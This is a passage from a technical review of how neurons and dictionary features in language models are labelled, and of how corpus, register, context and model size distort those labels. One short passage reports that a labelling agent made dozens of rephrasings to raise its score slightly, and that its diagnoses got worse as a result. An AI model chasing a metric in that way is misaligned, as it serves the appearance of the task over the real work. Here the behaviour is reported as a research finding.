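On dictionary features, PRISM's best label does no better than a single label from a method that also uses the feature's effect on the output. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than dictionary features, but their measure may be partly responsible for the difference. They average activations over a whole text, and their formula counts a comparison as a success only if the text about the concept has the strictly higher average. A dictionary feature is inactive on most texts, so the two averages can both be zero,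 which the formula counts as a failure. This could explain how the average score for Gemma fell to 0.43, below what guessing should achieve.

### Faults that imitate a mixture

PRISM's weakest step is inferring from dissimilar labels that a feature has several meanings. K-means returns five clusters whether the feature has one meaning or nine. Kopf and colleagues expect similar labels when there is only one meaning, but this depends on what separates the clusters. The embeddings represent whole excerpts, so k-means tends to group excerpts by topic even if the feature responds to the same word in all of them.

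A feature that is active on "a" and "an" may have excerpts from recipes, match reports, product reviews, travel diaries and local news, and the clusters may follow those topics. A good explainer would detect that the brackets always surround an article. But the explainer is instructed to look for overarching concepts and not to list the highlighted words or quote from the excerpts. It is likely to write five topical labels, and the feature will look polysemantic.

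This may have happened with neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, the example Kopf and colleagues use to introduce PRISM. OpenAI had listed the neuron as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns", and Kopf and colleagues conclude that it responds to several distinct concepts. But indefinite articles are also common in quantities and time periods ("a dozen", "a week") and in accounts of personal experiences ("I had a terrible flight"), so the label about articles might be right for every cluster. One could check by replacing "a" with "the" in excerpts from all five clusters. If the activation drops in every cluster, the neuron has one meaning and the topics are incidental. If it drops in only one, the case that the neuron responds to several concepts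 is much stronger.

The similarity score can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labels for the same meaning have a cosine of 0.9 and two unrelated labels have one of 0.4. If a feature has two unrelated meanings, one covering three clusters and the other covering two, four of the ten pairs of labels match and six do not, so the average is 0.6. If a feature for articles gets five topical labels with a cosine of 0.6 between each pair, the average is also 0.6. Kopf and colleagues compare their scores with those of randomly chosen labels, which shows how similar unconnected labels are. A comparison with features known to have one meaning would be more helpful, because it would show how much less similar the labels become when only the topics differ.

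The similarity of labels also does not depend on whether they are right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five labels were often nearly as dissimilar as random ones, which Kopf and colleagues take to mean that its features have more diverse descriptions. But those labels scored 0.52 on average, barely above chance. If an explainer fails to find the pattern and writes whatever each cluster suggests, the labels will differ regardless of what the feature does. The labels for Gemma's dictionary features were the most similar of all, yet on average they had no predictive value by the AUC test. These figures therefore do not show that the neurons of the 8-billion-parameter model are more mixed because the model is larger.

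As a human check, one co-author labelled the five clusters for each of six features without seeing Gemini's labels, then rated how polysemantic each feature seemed, from 0 to 1. The ratings correlated highly with the similarity scores. But the co-author worked from the same clusters as Gemini, so the check did not test the clustering, and clusters that follow topic would mislead both in the same way. Gemini also tended to include the surrounding context in its labels, while the co-author often named the concept alone. An explainer that includes context will give one concept five different labels in five contexts, so a context-dependent feature, or an ordinary one in varied texts, can look polysemantic.

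Good scores for all five labels wouldn't settle the question either. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that is active on pets. They compare four labels on six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They score each label by recall (the share of active cases that the label covers), precision (the share of covered cases that are active) and intersection over union (the number of cases that are both covered and active, divided by the number that are either).

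| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets but not to other animals, the labels "dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision, and a researcher who measures only precision might conclude that the neuron has two meanings. Tests on generated texts, such as PRISM's, have this bias because texts written to fit "dog" don't include the cats that also activate the neuron. Five labels that each pass such a test may therefore describe parts of one concept. Researchers can check for this by proposing a single label that covers all five and testing whether it excludes cases where the neuron is inactive. In this example, "pet" passes, but "animal" fails because it includes animals that don't activate the neuron.

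### Faults that hide a mixture or a context

A label can also make a feature look simpler than it is. Oikarinen and colleagues treat polysemanticity and context dependence as opposite risks. The label "A" is too specific for a polysemantic feature that is active on "A or B", and too generic for a context-dependent feature that is active on "A in context C". A trustworthy score for the label should fall in both cases.

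Researchers tested 18 methods for scoring how well a label describes a neuron, using neurons in image and language models. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the inputs that the correct label covers, to imitate a label that is too specific. In the extra labels test, they added random wrong inputs until the label covered twice as many, to imitate one that is too generic. A method passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in each test. Only five clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

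The failures matter especially for context dependence. Recall never fell in the extra labels test, so human raters who see only a feature's top passages cannot catch a label that is too broad. AUC fell noticeably for only 59% of neurons. Correlation passed when the test inputs were sampled uniformly, but it fell for only 60% of neurons when half the inputs came from the top of the activation range, as in the method of Bills and colleagues.

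The reason is that most features are rarely active. The scaling feature in GPT-2 Small, for example, is active on 0.012% of tokens. If a label covers all of those tokens and an equal number of others, half of what it covers is wrong, and the F1 score drops from 1 to 0.67. But the AUC drops only to 0.99994, because the wrongly covered tokens are such a small part of all the inactive ones. A small random sample is also unlikely to reveal the error. Twenty passages of 32 tokens contain 640 tokens, and the chance that the label wrongly covers any of them is about 7%.

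Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that the two checks are a minimum requirement. The checks also add or remove inputs at random, whereas real mistakes have a pattern. The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got nearly identical results. They also compared how reliably each method ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with a known function. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, but fell to 0.66 when half the inputs were chosen from those that activated the neuron most.

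Better test passages would also expose broad labels. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They look for close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, rather than using random passages where it is inactive. If a feature responds only to obligations in contracts, "you gotta pay me back by Friday" is a close negative that shows the label "obligation" is too broad.

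The same kind of test can correct a label while the explainer is still working on it. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave a language model tools to investigate features instead of only reading passages. For one feature that seemed to respond to the word "video", this agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that they did not activate the feature. This negative result helped reveal the context missing from the obvious label, which was recorded evidence.

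Close negatives, which are passages that fit the label but leave the feature inactive, reveal when a label is too broad, but not when it omits a second meaning. Suppose a feature responds to duties and dates, but its label is "duties". Every sentence about a duty may activate the feature, and in that case no close negative will contradict the label. To find the dates, a researcher has to search the passages that activate the feature for ones that don't fit the label.

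The format of a label can make an omission easier to spot. Ma and colleagues split labels into separate components and refine them over several rounds arranged as a tree. They report that both changes improve the labels. Boggust and colleagues replace free text with a small formal language. Its basic parts match an exact string, the forms of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring") or a category of meaning ("red", "blue"). Operators restrict a part to a context or join two parts as alternatives. This language gives "words for duty, in the context of contracts" and "words for duty, or dates" different structures, whereas an ordinary label such as "duties and contract dates" could mean either.

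Boggust and colleagues based the language on a manual survey of thousands of features, in which dependence on context was one of the recurring patterns. They tested it on 100 features per layer in each of three sets of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. The structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 for the method behind the Neuronpedia labels. They were also more consistent across features with similar functions. If two runs of such an explainer disagree, a researcher can see whether they differ on the concept, the context or the presence of an alternative. The explainer can still choose the wrong structure, and it still has only the passages it is given to work from.

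### When careful labels score badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne started with the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, gave to the first 50 features in one dictionary for Gemma 2. They judged 19 of them to be failures. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input although the feature was about the output, two were false, and three were unclear or too long. One of the false labels was "short substrings" for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". Someone who saw only that label might have concluded that the feature had no clear meaning, although it follows an unusually simple rule.

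They then compared Delphi with their agent and with human interpretability researchers, who could write their own test sentences and change a feature's activation to see what the model did. The same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored all the labels for 27 features.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding-based score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
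| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne give 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi in their summary. The human figure is for detection alone, while the other two are averages over all three scores. The humans' average over all three was 67.6%, still clearly worse than the other two.

They offer the result as "weak evidence" that the features themselves limit the scores, because many are mixed or otherwise too untidy for any short label to describe. The evidence is weak, but their own examples suggest at least as strongly that the scorer is the problem. For one feature, a human wrote that it is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% for detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. If the human was right, Delphi's label omits two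 of the three phrases and still scores far higher, so these scores are not evidence that the feature has no good label.

Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the pattern to the range of activations. The strongest passages often look clean, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A researcher who tries to account for the weaker passages writes a qualified label, and the scorer has trouble applying the qualifications. Kopf and colleagues provide some support for this. They repeated PRISM on different parts of the activation range in GPT-2 XL, and the best of five labels scored 0.85 for excerpts from the top quarter and 0.69 for those from the bottom quarter, which is about the same as for random sentences. Weak activations may contain a second meaning or may be noise that no label should cover, and a low score is consistent with either.

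The best evidence that the features themselves limit the scores is that scores varied with how concentrated a feature's activations were. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activations, and 76.7% for features where no token accounted for a tenth. However, each group had only five features, and a feature with spread-out activations can still have a single meaning. For example, a feature for sarcasm would be active on thousands of different tokens.

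Optimising for the score made the agent worse at diagnosing features. In one case it identified possible polysemanticity, tested four theories in five rounds, and then made 45 attempts to rephrase its label, which raised the score by 2%. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's, because the scorer gave such labels higher scores.

### Many features with one label

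Labels also hide context when a short phrase fits many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 dictionary features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The experts labelled 101 features "plural nouns".

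McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). Several features therefore share one description, which is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one feature has several meanings.

The experts' notes contain details that the short labels omit. Some of the "plural nouns" features are active in algebra, others in scientific text, and others make "are" or "were" more likely to come next. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had words such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except" in them. Someone who copied only the labels would lose the contexts that the experts had found. If a "plural nouns" feature then failed to respond to plural nouns in a chat, the feature or the model would seem defective.

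The exact rate of 82.1% is not a reliable estimate for other sets of features. The experts labelled many features from the same area of grammar, as McCann acknowledges for Gemma, and this makes shared labels more likely. Some of the overlap may also be harmless, because a model can represent the same concept in several layers. McCann expects automatic methods to give features the same label even more often, but didn't test this.

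Detection scoring can't reveal the problem, since it tests only whether a label predicts one feature's activity. The same label can score well for each of a hundred features active on similar text. High scores are also poor evidence of understanding because, as McCann notes from earlier work, labels for networks with random weights can score about as well.

McCann's remedy is to test each feature f against its neighbours, the features most often active in the same places. For each neighbour g, the scorer reads one text where f is active and g is not, and one where g is active and f is not. It rates both texts against f's label and is correct if it rates the first one higher. If the label fits both features equally well, the scorer will be correct about half the time. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test would take roughly 32 times as much computation as a single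 detection score, and McCann has not run it.

The test would also be useful beyond McCann's original purpose. Suppose f responds to duties only in contracts and g responds to duties everywhere, but both are labeled "duties". The texts where only g is active will include duties outside contracts, which fit the label just as well, so the omitted context lowers the score. Now suppose f responds to both duties and dates. The texts where only f is active will be mostly about dates, and a scorer given the label "duties" will choose g's texts instead, so the score may fall below one half. In both cases, the texts the scorer gets wrong show what is missing from the label.

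## Evidence from activations in different corpora and registers

An explainer can only describe the passages it receives, and those come from a particular body of text, or corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron can have a clear but different label in each of several corpora.

### One neuron in several corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT's last layer summarizes a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron, they then read the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most strongly.

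The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 are questions about what a song means, so the obvious label is "questions about songs". The top sentences from the question-answering dataset begin with a date and report an event, such as the ramming of a German bomber in September 1940. The top sentences from the novels describe someone taking a document, business card or walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. An explainer given passages from only one of these corpora could return the same clear label on every run.

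To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether it contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons), or ten sentences drawn at random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
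|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against labeling neurons from their top passages. Annotators found patterns in the top sentences for a random direction as often as in those for a neuron, even though nothing in training pushes a random direction to have a meaning of its own. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents anything.

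Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average may rest on few neurons, because the counts for the separate corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25 and seem to be counts of sentence sets, not of neurons examined in all four corpora. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another.

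### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the changing labels by distinguishing three ways in which a model can arrange a concept among its activations.

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. If duty were a global concept, sentences further along its direction would more often be about duties, whether they came from contracts, novels or chats.
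- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies. Moving along it might lead to more duties among contracts and to nothing in particular among novels.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about duties lie close together, but no direction leads steadily to more of them.

Local concepts can produce a convincing label by accident. Along any direction, some cluster of similar sentences must lie furthest out, and the top ten sentences come from that cluster. The four corpora occupy different regions (a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy), so the furthest cluster differs between corpora.

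To look for the other two kinds, they sorted each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the count of a given token rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. A random order would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time. In single corpora, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four. If the corpora were unrelated, multiplying the single-corpus rates would give about 0.5%, so BERT does have some global directions. Most of the steady trends, though, appear in only one or two corpora. The tokens with the most trends across the corpora include quotation marks, "can", "is" and "are", which few people would choose as a label after reading ten sentences about songs.

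The evidence for local concepts is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely the top ten sentences resemble a cluster of near neighbours. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both averages are low for a measure that can reach 1.

They also found that unusual sentences rank in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when they removed these outliers. Still, a researcher who sees a striking passage among a feature's top activations should check how many other features it activates.

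### What a change of corpus implies about size

BERT had the same weights and the same 768 neurons throughout, so model size cannot explain the change of label. But a researcher who labelled a small model's neurons using novels and a large model's neurons using Wikipedia would find different kinds of label, and might wrongly conclude that the larger model had neurons for history because of its size.

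Limited capacity may still partly explain why such different sentences activate one neuron. The toy networks packed together concepts that seldom occurred at the same time, and questions about songs and reports of air battles rarely appear in the same sentence. But Bolukbasi and colleagues did not train a wider BERT, so their results do not show whether more neurons would have separated these two topics.

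The three labels also don't prove that neuron 221 is polysemantic. Every sentence gives a BERT neuron some value, typically between −1 and 1, so every corpus has ten top sentences even if the neuron responds to nothing in it. In comparisons between pairs of corpora for each neuron, the ranges of the top ten values overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other cases, even the weakest top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than the strongest from the other. The label from the corpus with lower values may then describe mediocre activations.

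Ranking passages from all corpora on one scale would expose this. The check is easier with dictionary features because they are exactly zero on most text. If a feature is never active in a corpus of novels, the novels give no basis for a label, but the lack of activation is informative as long as the corpus contains the content in question.

### Image neurons with two labels

The choice of data has a similar effect on image models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled neurons in a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had marked objects and their parts. Their method compares where a neuron is active in an image with where people marked a concept such as "horse", and scores the overlap by intersection over union. The neuron's label is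 the best-scoring concept, provided it scores at least 0.04.

Of 123 neurons labeled using both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 had very different labels in the two collections according to the main text, or 69 according to the supplement. For example, neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" in ADE20k and "horse" in Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these neurons were polysemantic. They reasoned that if neuron 239 responded to both pool tables and horses, "horse" should also pass the threshold in ADE20k, or "pool table" in Pascal. The scores were 0.011 and 0, respectively. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both concepts within a single dataset, so the researchers ruled out polysemanticity as the general cause.

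Scoring both concepts in both collections is the right idea, but a score of zero may reflect only a difference in names. ADE20k uses "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal uses "bus" and "airplane". All 13 neurons whose Pascal label is "bus" or "airplane" score exactly 0 for that label in ADE20k, probably only because ADE20k lacks the name. Neuron 104, for example, is labeled "cradle" in ADE20k, with a score of 0.081, and "bus" in Pascal. Since "cradle" was its top-scoring label in ADE20k, "autobus" must have scored no higher than 0.081, but it could still have passed 0.04, in which case the neuron responded to both concepts.

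Some of the 69 disagreements also depend on how specific the labels are. For example, two neurons labelled "car" in one collection and "bus" in the other could respond to vehicles in general. The figure of 7 in 69 therefore probably underestimates the share of mixed neurons, though nobody can say by how much without scoring matching names.

In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a direction for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling", separately in the two collections. Each direction recognised its concept well in its own collection, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine below 0.1.

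### The same word as slang and in its literal sense

Corpora differ in topic, sentence length and style at the same time. A controlled comparison changes fewer things. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) compared slang and literal uses of the same words. One of their English words was "fire", which appears in a sentence about a fire in London 300 years ago and in "That movie was straight fire."

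They collected 8,621 such uses in English, Hebrew and Russian, covering 163 words, and ran them through Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model from Google with 9 billion parameters. At two layers, 9 and 20, they recorded which of 131,072 dictionary features were active on the word itself. For each feature i, they computed

Δᵢ = P(fᵢ > 0 | slang) − P(fᵢ > 0 | literal)

Δ is how much more often the feature is active on slang uses of "fire" than on literal ones. A feature that responds to the spelling "fire" in any sense has a Δ near zero, however often it is active.

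Kialy and colleagues then listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. More than 200 at each layer were on only one list, so most of the listed features distinguish slang from literal uses in a single language.

Features that are often active are more likely to reach a list by luck, so the overlap expected from three random lists of 100, about 0.00006 features on average, is a poor baseline. The researchers instead shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times, recomputing the lists and counting the overlap each time. Shuffling keeps every feature's overall activity and removes only its connection with slang. The average overlap was 0.74 and the highest was 7, so an overlap of 9 or 10 is very unlikely to be chance. The test does not identify which aspects of slang the shared features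 respond to.

Feature 93521 at layer 20, one of the ten, was active on 40.7% of the slang tokens and 1.0% of the literal ones in English. The rates were 43.0% and 1.0% in Russian, and 13.4% and 0.3% in Hebrew. As a slang detector across all three languages, it had a precision of 0.966 and a recall of 0.240.

The feature's precision depends on how common slang is in the sample, and slang made up about 41% of the tokens in this one. The feature was active on roughly 0.6% of literal tokens overall. If only one use in a hundred were slang, its precision would drop to about 0.3, meaning that most of its activations would fall on literal uses. Someone who examined the same feature on encyclopedia text could therefore reasonably doubt the label "slang".

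The low recall may mean that the feature responds to slang in general but misses most of it, or that it responds to a narrower kind of slang. The tokens it most promotes in the model's output include "vibes", "dope", "coolest" and "awesome", which suggests that the narrower kind is slang expressing approval. Such slang is also common in the data. Russian words for a bomb, a gun and a fire, all of which can mean "excellent", make up 35% of the Russian slang uses. A breakdown by word would show whether the feature is also active on slang that doesn't express approval, such as "man" as a form of address.

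### From slang to register

Kialy and colleagues also changed the model's activations to see whether the shared features affect its writing. They averaged the directions dᵢ of the ten features at layer 20, scaled the result to a length of 1, and added it to the activations h at every generated token:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the text less formal and a negative α more formal. The model completed 20 sentence openings in nine languages at six values of α, and GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In every language, formality fell as α rose. Average formality in the six languages not used to choose the features fell from 0.548 at α = −150 to 0.245 at α = 100.

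As a control, they repeated the procedure in English and German with random sets of ten features. The average formality of the English completions stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 with the random sets, but fell from 0.615 to 0.165 with the shared features over the same range, which extended slightly beyond where the text remained fluent. The drop is therefore specific to the shared features. The ratings are rough, since GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at only 0.62 with human ones, and at 0.37 for Russian.

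The intervention worked in six more languages, which is good evidence that the features are related to informality beyond the words in the sample. But they could still represent enthusiastic approval rather than register, because most of the openings invite an opinion ("In my opinion, the movie was", "The coffee from that shop tastes"), and a model that writes "awesome" more often will also get a lower formality rating. Openings that call for directions or a summary of a lease would be a better test. The intervention also changed all ten features together, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

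Kialy and colleagues concede that the slang and literal uses of a word can also differ in meaning, topic, emotion and social stance. They doubt that anyone could separate register completely from meaning, since speakers create a register partly through what they choose to say. They describe the features as strongly associated with informal register.

Their comparison finds features for slang uses of a word, but it could also miss features for the register of a passage. They took most of the literal sentences from the same sources as the slang, and many of these are casual too, for example "I think I better go home before I'm sick." A feature that responds to casual text in general would be active on both kinds of sentence and get a Δ near zero.

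Feature 115163 may be an example. It distinguishes slang from literal uses in Hebrew and Russian but has a Δ of zero in English, even though the words it promotes include "stuff", "crazy" and "gonna". The feature could depend on the language. Its Δ would also be zero if it responds to casual text and the English sources are casual throughout. Measuring its activation rate on formal English would distinguish between these explanations.

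### Whether dictionary features separate senses

For "fire", a researcher also needs to know whether the dictionary separates the word's senses at all. Minegishi and colleagues tested for such separation using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. They looked at which dictionary feature was most active on the shared word in each sentence. An ideal dictionary would have the same top feature when the meanings match and different top features when they differ.

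Their results for three public sets of dictionaries, expressed as the share of pairs with the same top feature, are as follows.

| Subject model | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature was almost as likely to stay the same when the meaning changed as when it didn't. Even for GPT-2 Small, 62% of the pairs with different meanings shared a top feature. A label for such a feature would cover unrelated meanings, but many of these features may respond to the spelling, while less active features represent the meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may not be the one that represents the meaning.

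The share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, called specificity, is misleading by itself. A dictionary with random activations would almost never repeat a top feature and would score nearly 100%, so the same-meaning pairs are an essential control. Those pairs also depend on how finely meanings are divided. "Space" in a jungle clearing and "space" between someone's teeth count as the same meaning, so a dictionary that separates them scores lower.

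The largest of the three subject models did worse than GPT-2 Small, but this isn't evidence about the effect of size, because the dictionaries came from different developers and different layers. Within GPT-2 Small alone, specificity improved from around the sixth layer on. It was also higher for the output of attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens. A feature from an early layer may therefore be active on every sense of "fire" because the model has not yet used the rest of the sentence to tell the senses apart. But specificity is only half of the test, and attention scored lower overall because its top feature also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same.

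### Context that builds up over a conversation

A labelling method that uses passages of 32 tokens can reveal dependence on nearby words, but not on text several pages earlier. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such long-range effects, mainly in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and fitted a direction that separated the factual answers from the false ones. They then summed the difference over the questions:

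margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the position along the direction, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false answer. A positive margin means factual answers lie further along the direction than false ones, and a negative margin means the reverse.

In a simple trial, the conversation began with the announcement that it was "opposite day" and that the model should answer every question wrongly. After a few exchanges, the margin was negative. The direction might have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on questions both with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that it had to identify true answers in both cases.

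The new direction also reversed in longer conversations for only some questions. When the researchers replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious, the margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the model's own experience. The effect was about the same whether the model had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had inserted a script. A science-fiction story that the prompt presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

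The results fit two descriptions. The direction may represent truth, with the conversation changing what the model treats as true. Or it may represent something like "the answer that suits the current role", which matches the truth until the role changes. Lampinen and colleagues say their findings are consistent with a model that adapts to a role. If the second description is correct, "factual" was the wrong label, even though it was accurate for every short passage.

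They fitted their directions to labelled answers and did not examine individual dictionary features. They argue that the finding is also a problem for sparse autoencoders, which assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a context. Whether particular dictionary features reverse in this way remains to be tested. Until then, researchers should include some long contexts when they test a label.

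### Crossing content with register

Each of these comparisons includes some other difference besides the one of interest. Researchers can avoid this by varying content and register independently, so that each piece of content appears in every register. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) gives an example of the materials needed for this. Its sentences are generated by a grammar and labelled for voice, tense, subject area and sentiment, and a researcher can combine these properties freely.

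For the obligation feature, one could write passages about duties, dates and furniture, each once in the style of a contract and once in the style of a chat. Duties match the expected label, dates match the suspected second meaning, and furniture is a neutral comparison. The three columns on the right show how different kinds of feature would respond.

| Passage | Mixed: duties and dates | Represents formal register | Duties, switched on by register |
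|---|---|---|---|
| Duty, contract | Active | Active | Active |
| Duty, chat | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Date, contract | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Date, chat | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Furniture, contract | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Furniture, chat | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

If unrelated contents activate a feature within one register and neutral content in that register does not, this suggests polysemanticity. Context dependence is more likely when the same content affects the feature differently in different registers. If everything in a contract activates the feature, it represents the register itself, and "formal legal wording" is a good label. The comparison needs neutral content, such as text about furniture, because without it a feature for formal register would seem to respond to a mixture of duties and dates, and only in contracts.

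Real features will be active on some share of the passages in each row. The dependence on register is then the difference between two differences:

[P(duty, contract) − P(furniture, contract)] − [P(duty, chat) − P(furniture, chat)]

If the four rates are 70%, 5%, 6% and 3% in the order of the formula, the result is 65 − 3 = 62 percentage points, so duties raise the rate greatly in contracts and hardly at all in chats. If they are 70%, 66%, 6% and 3%, the result is 4 − 3 = 1 point. The feature still distinguishes contracts from chats, whatever the passage is about.

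A large result can arise in two ways that the activation record alone cannot distinguish. A sparse autoencoder's encoder sets negative values to zero. Suppose a feature's constant bᵢ is −3, and duty and formal wording each add 2. A formally worded duty gives 1, while a casually worded duty and a formal remark about furniture each give −1, which becomes 0. The feature responds to two concepts and needs both to become active, much like the joint feature in the three-concept dictionary, but it looks like a duty feature that register switches on.

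The value before the cutoff distinguishes the cases. In this example, duty adds 2 in both registers, so the difference between the differences is zero. If duty added 2 in contracts and nothing in chats, the subject model itself would represent duty differently in the two registers along the direction that the feature reads. The same check works for a neuron, using the value before the function φ.

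Many dates in contracts are deadlines, which are also duties, so "this lease was signed on 1 March" is a better test than "rent is due on 1 March". The chat passages should not all be shorter than the contract passages. Each kind of content should also appear in several wordings and across several topics, to avoid the problem with PRISM's clusters.

Another control is to add context that has nothing to do with register. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding context or a wrapper around a prompt changed the set of active dictionary features more than two kinds of local edit did. If an irrelevant paragraph before a sentence about a duty suppresses the feature as much as a casual style does, register is not the reason for the drop. The size of a change in active features is also a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026)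 reports a mismatch between the two when researchers edited the meaning of sentences in controlled ways.

A feature can also look inactive in a corpus because the sample is too small. Feature 93521 was active on only 13.4% of Hebrew slang tokens. A researcher who tested ten independent tokens would have a 24% chance of seeing no activity, and might conclude that the feature works only in English and Russian. With thirty tokens, the chance is about 1%.

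These patterns can't show that model size is the cause, because all six rows come from one model, but they can be compared across models. If a small model's feature is active on duties and dates in both registers, and its nearest counterpart in a larger model is active only on duties, that gives some support to the size explanation. Both models must be given the same passages, which should cover more than one kind of text. Dravid and colleagues found that Rosetta neurons shift towards code and mathematics in larger models, so someone comparing the models only on chats could mistake a change in what the clean neurons respond to for a loss of clean neurons.

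## Evidence from models of different sizes

If a feature's label is unclear because of the model's size, a model of another size should have a clearer one. Several groups have compared models of different sizes, with results that seem to conflict. Some found larger models harder to label, one found that larger models represent many concepts more cleanly, and others found no effect. Much of the conflict comes from which neurons each group studied. As models grow, one set of neurons becomes cleaner, but the rest, which increasingly outnumber it, do not.

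### The case for blaming size

The size explanation has two versions, one for small models and one for large ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of interpretability research, gives the first as the standard account of polysemanticity, in which a neuron encodes several features because the model has a limited number of neurons. The toy networks support this account, and if it is right, labels should improve as models grow.

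The second version predicts the opposite. Bills and colleagues applied their labelling procedure to subject models of different sizes, and according to the summary in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, explanation scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. Someone could therefore attribute a vague label to model size whether the model is large or small, citing this measured trend in the first case and a theory in the second.

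The best evidence that size has regular effects on neurons comes from Dravid and colleagues, who counted Rosetta neurons in models of many sizes.

### Counting the neurons that models share

To find Rosetta neurons, Dravid and colleagues took two language models of about the same size from different families and proceeded as follows.

1. Run about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection, through both models. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so cut the text only where both have a boundary, and average each neuron's activations within each piece.
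2. Compute the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
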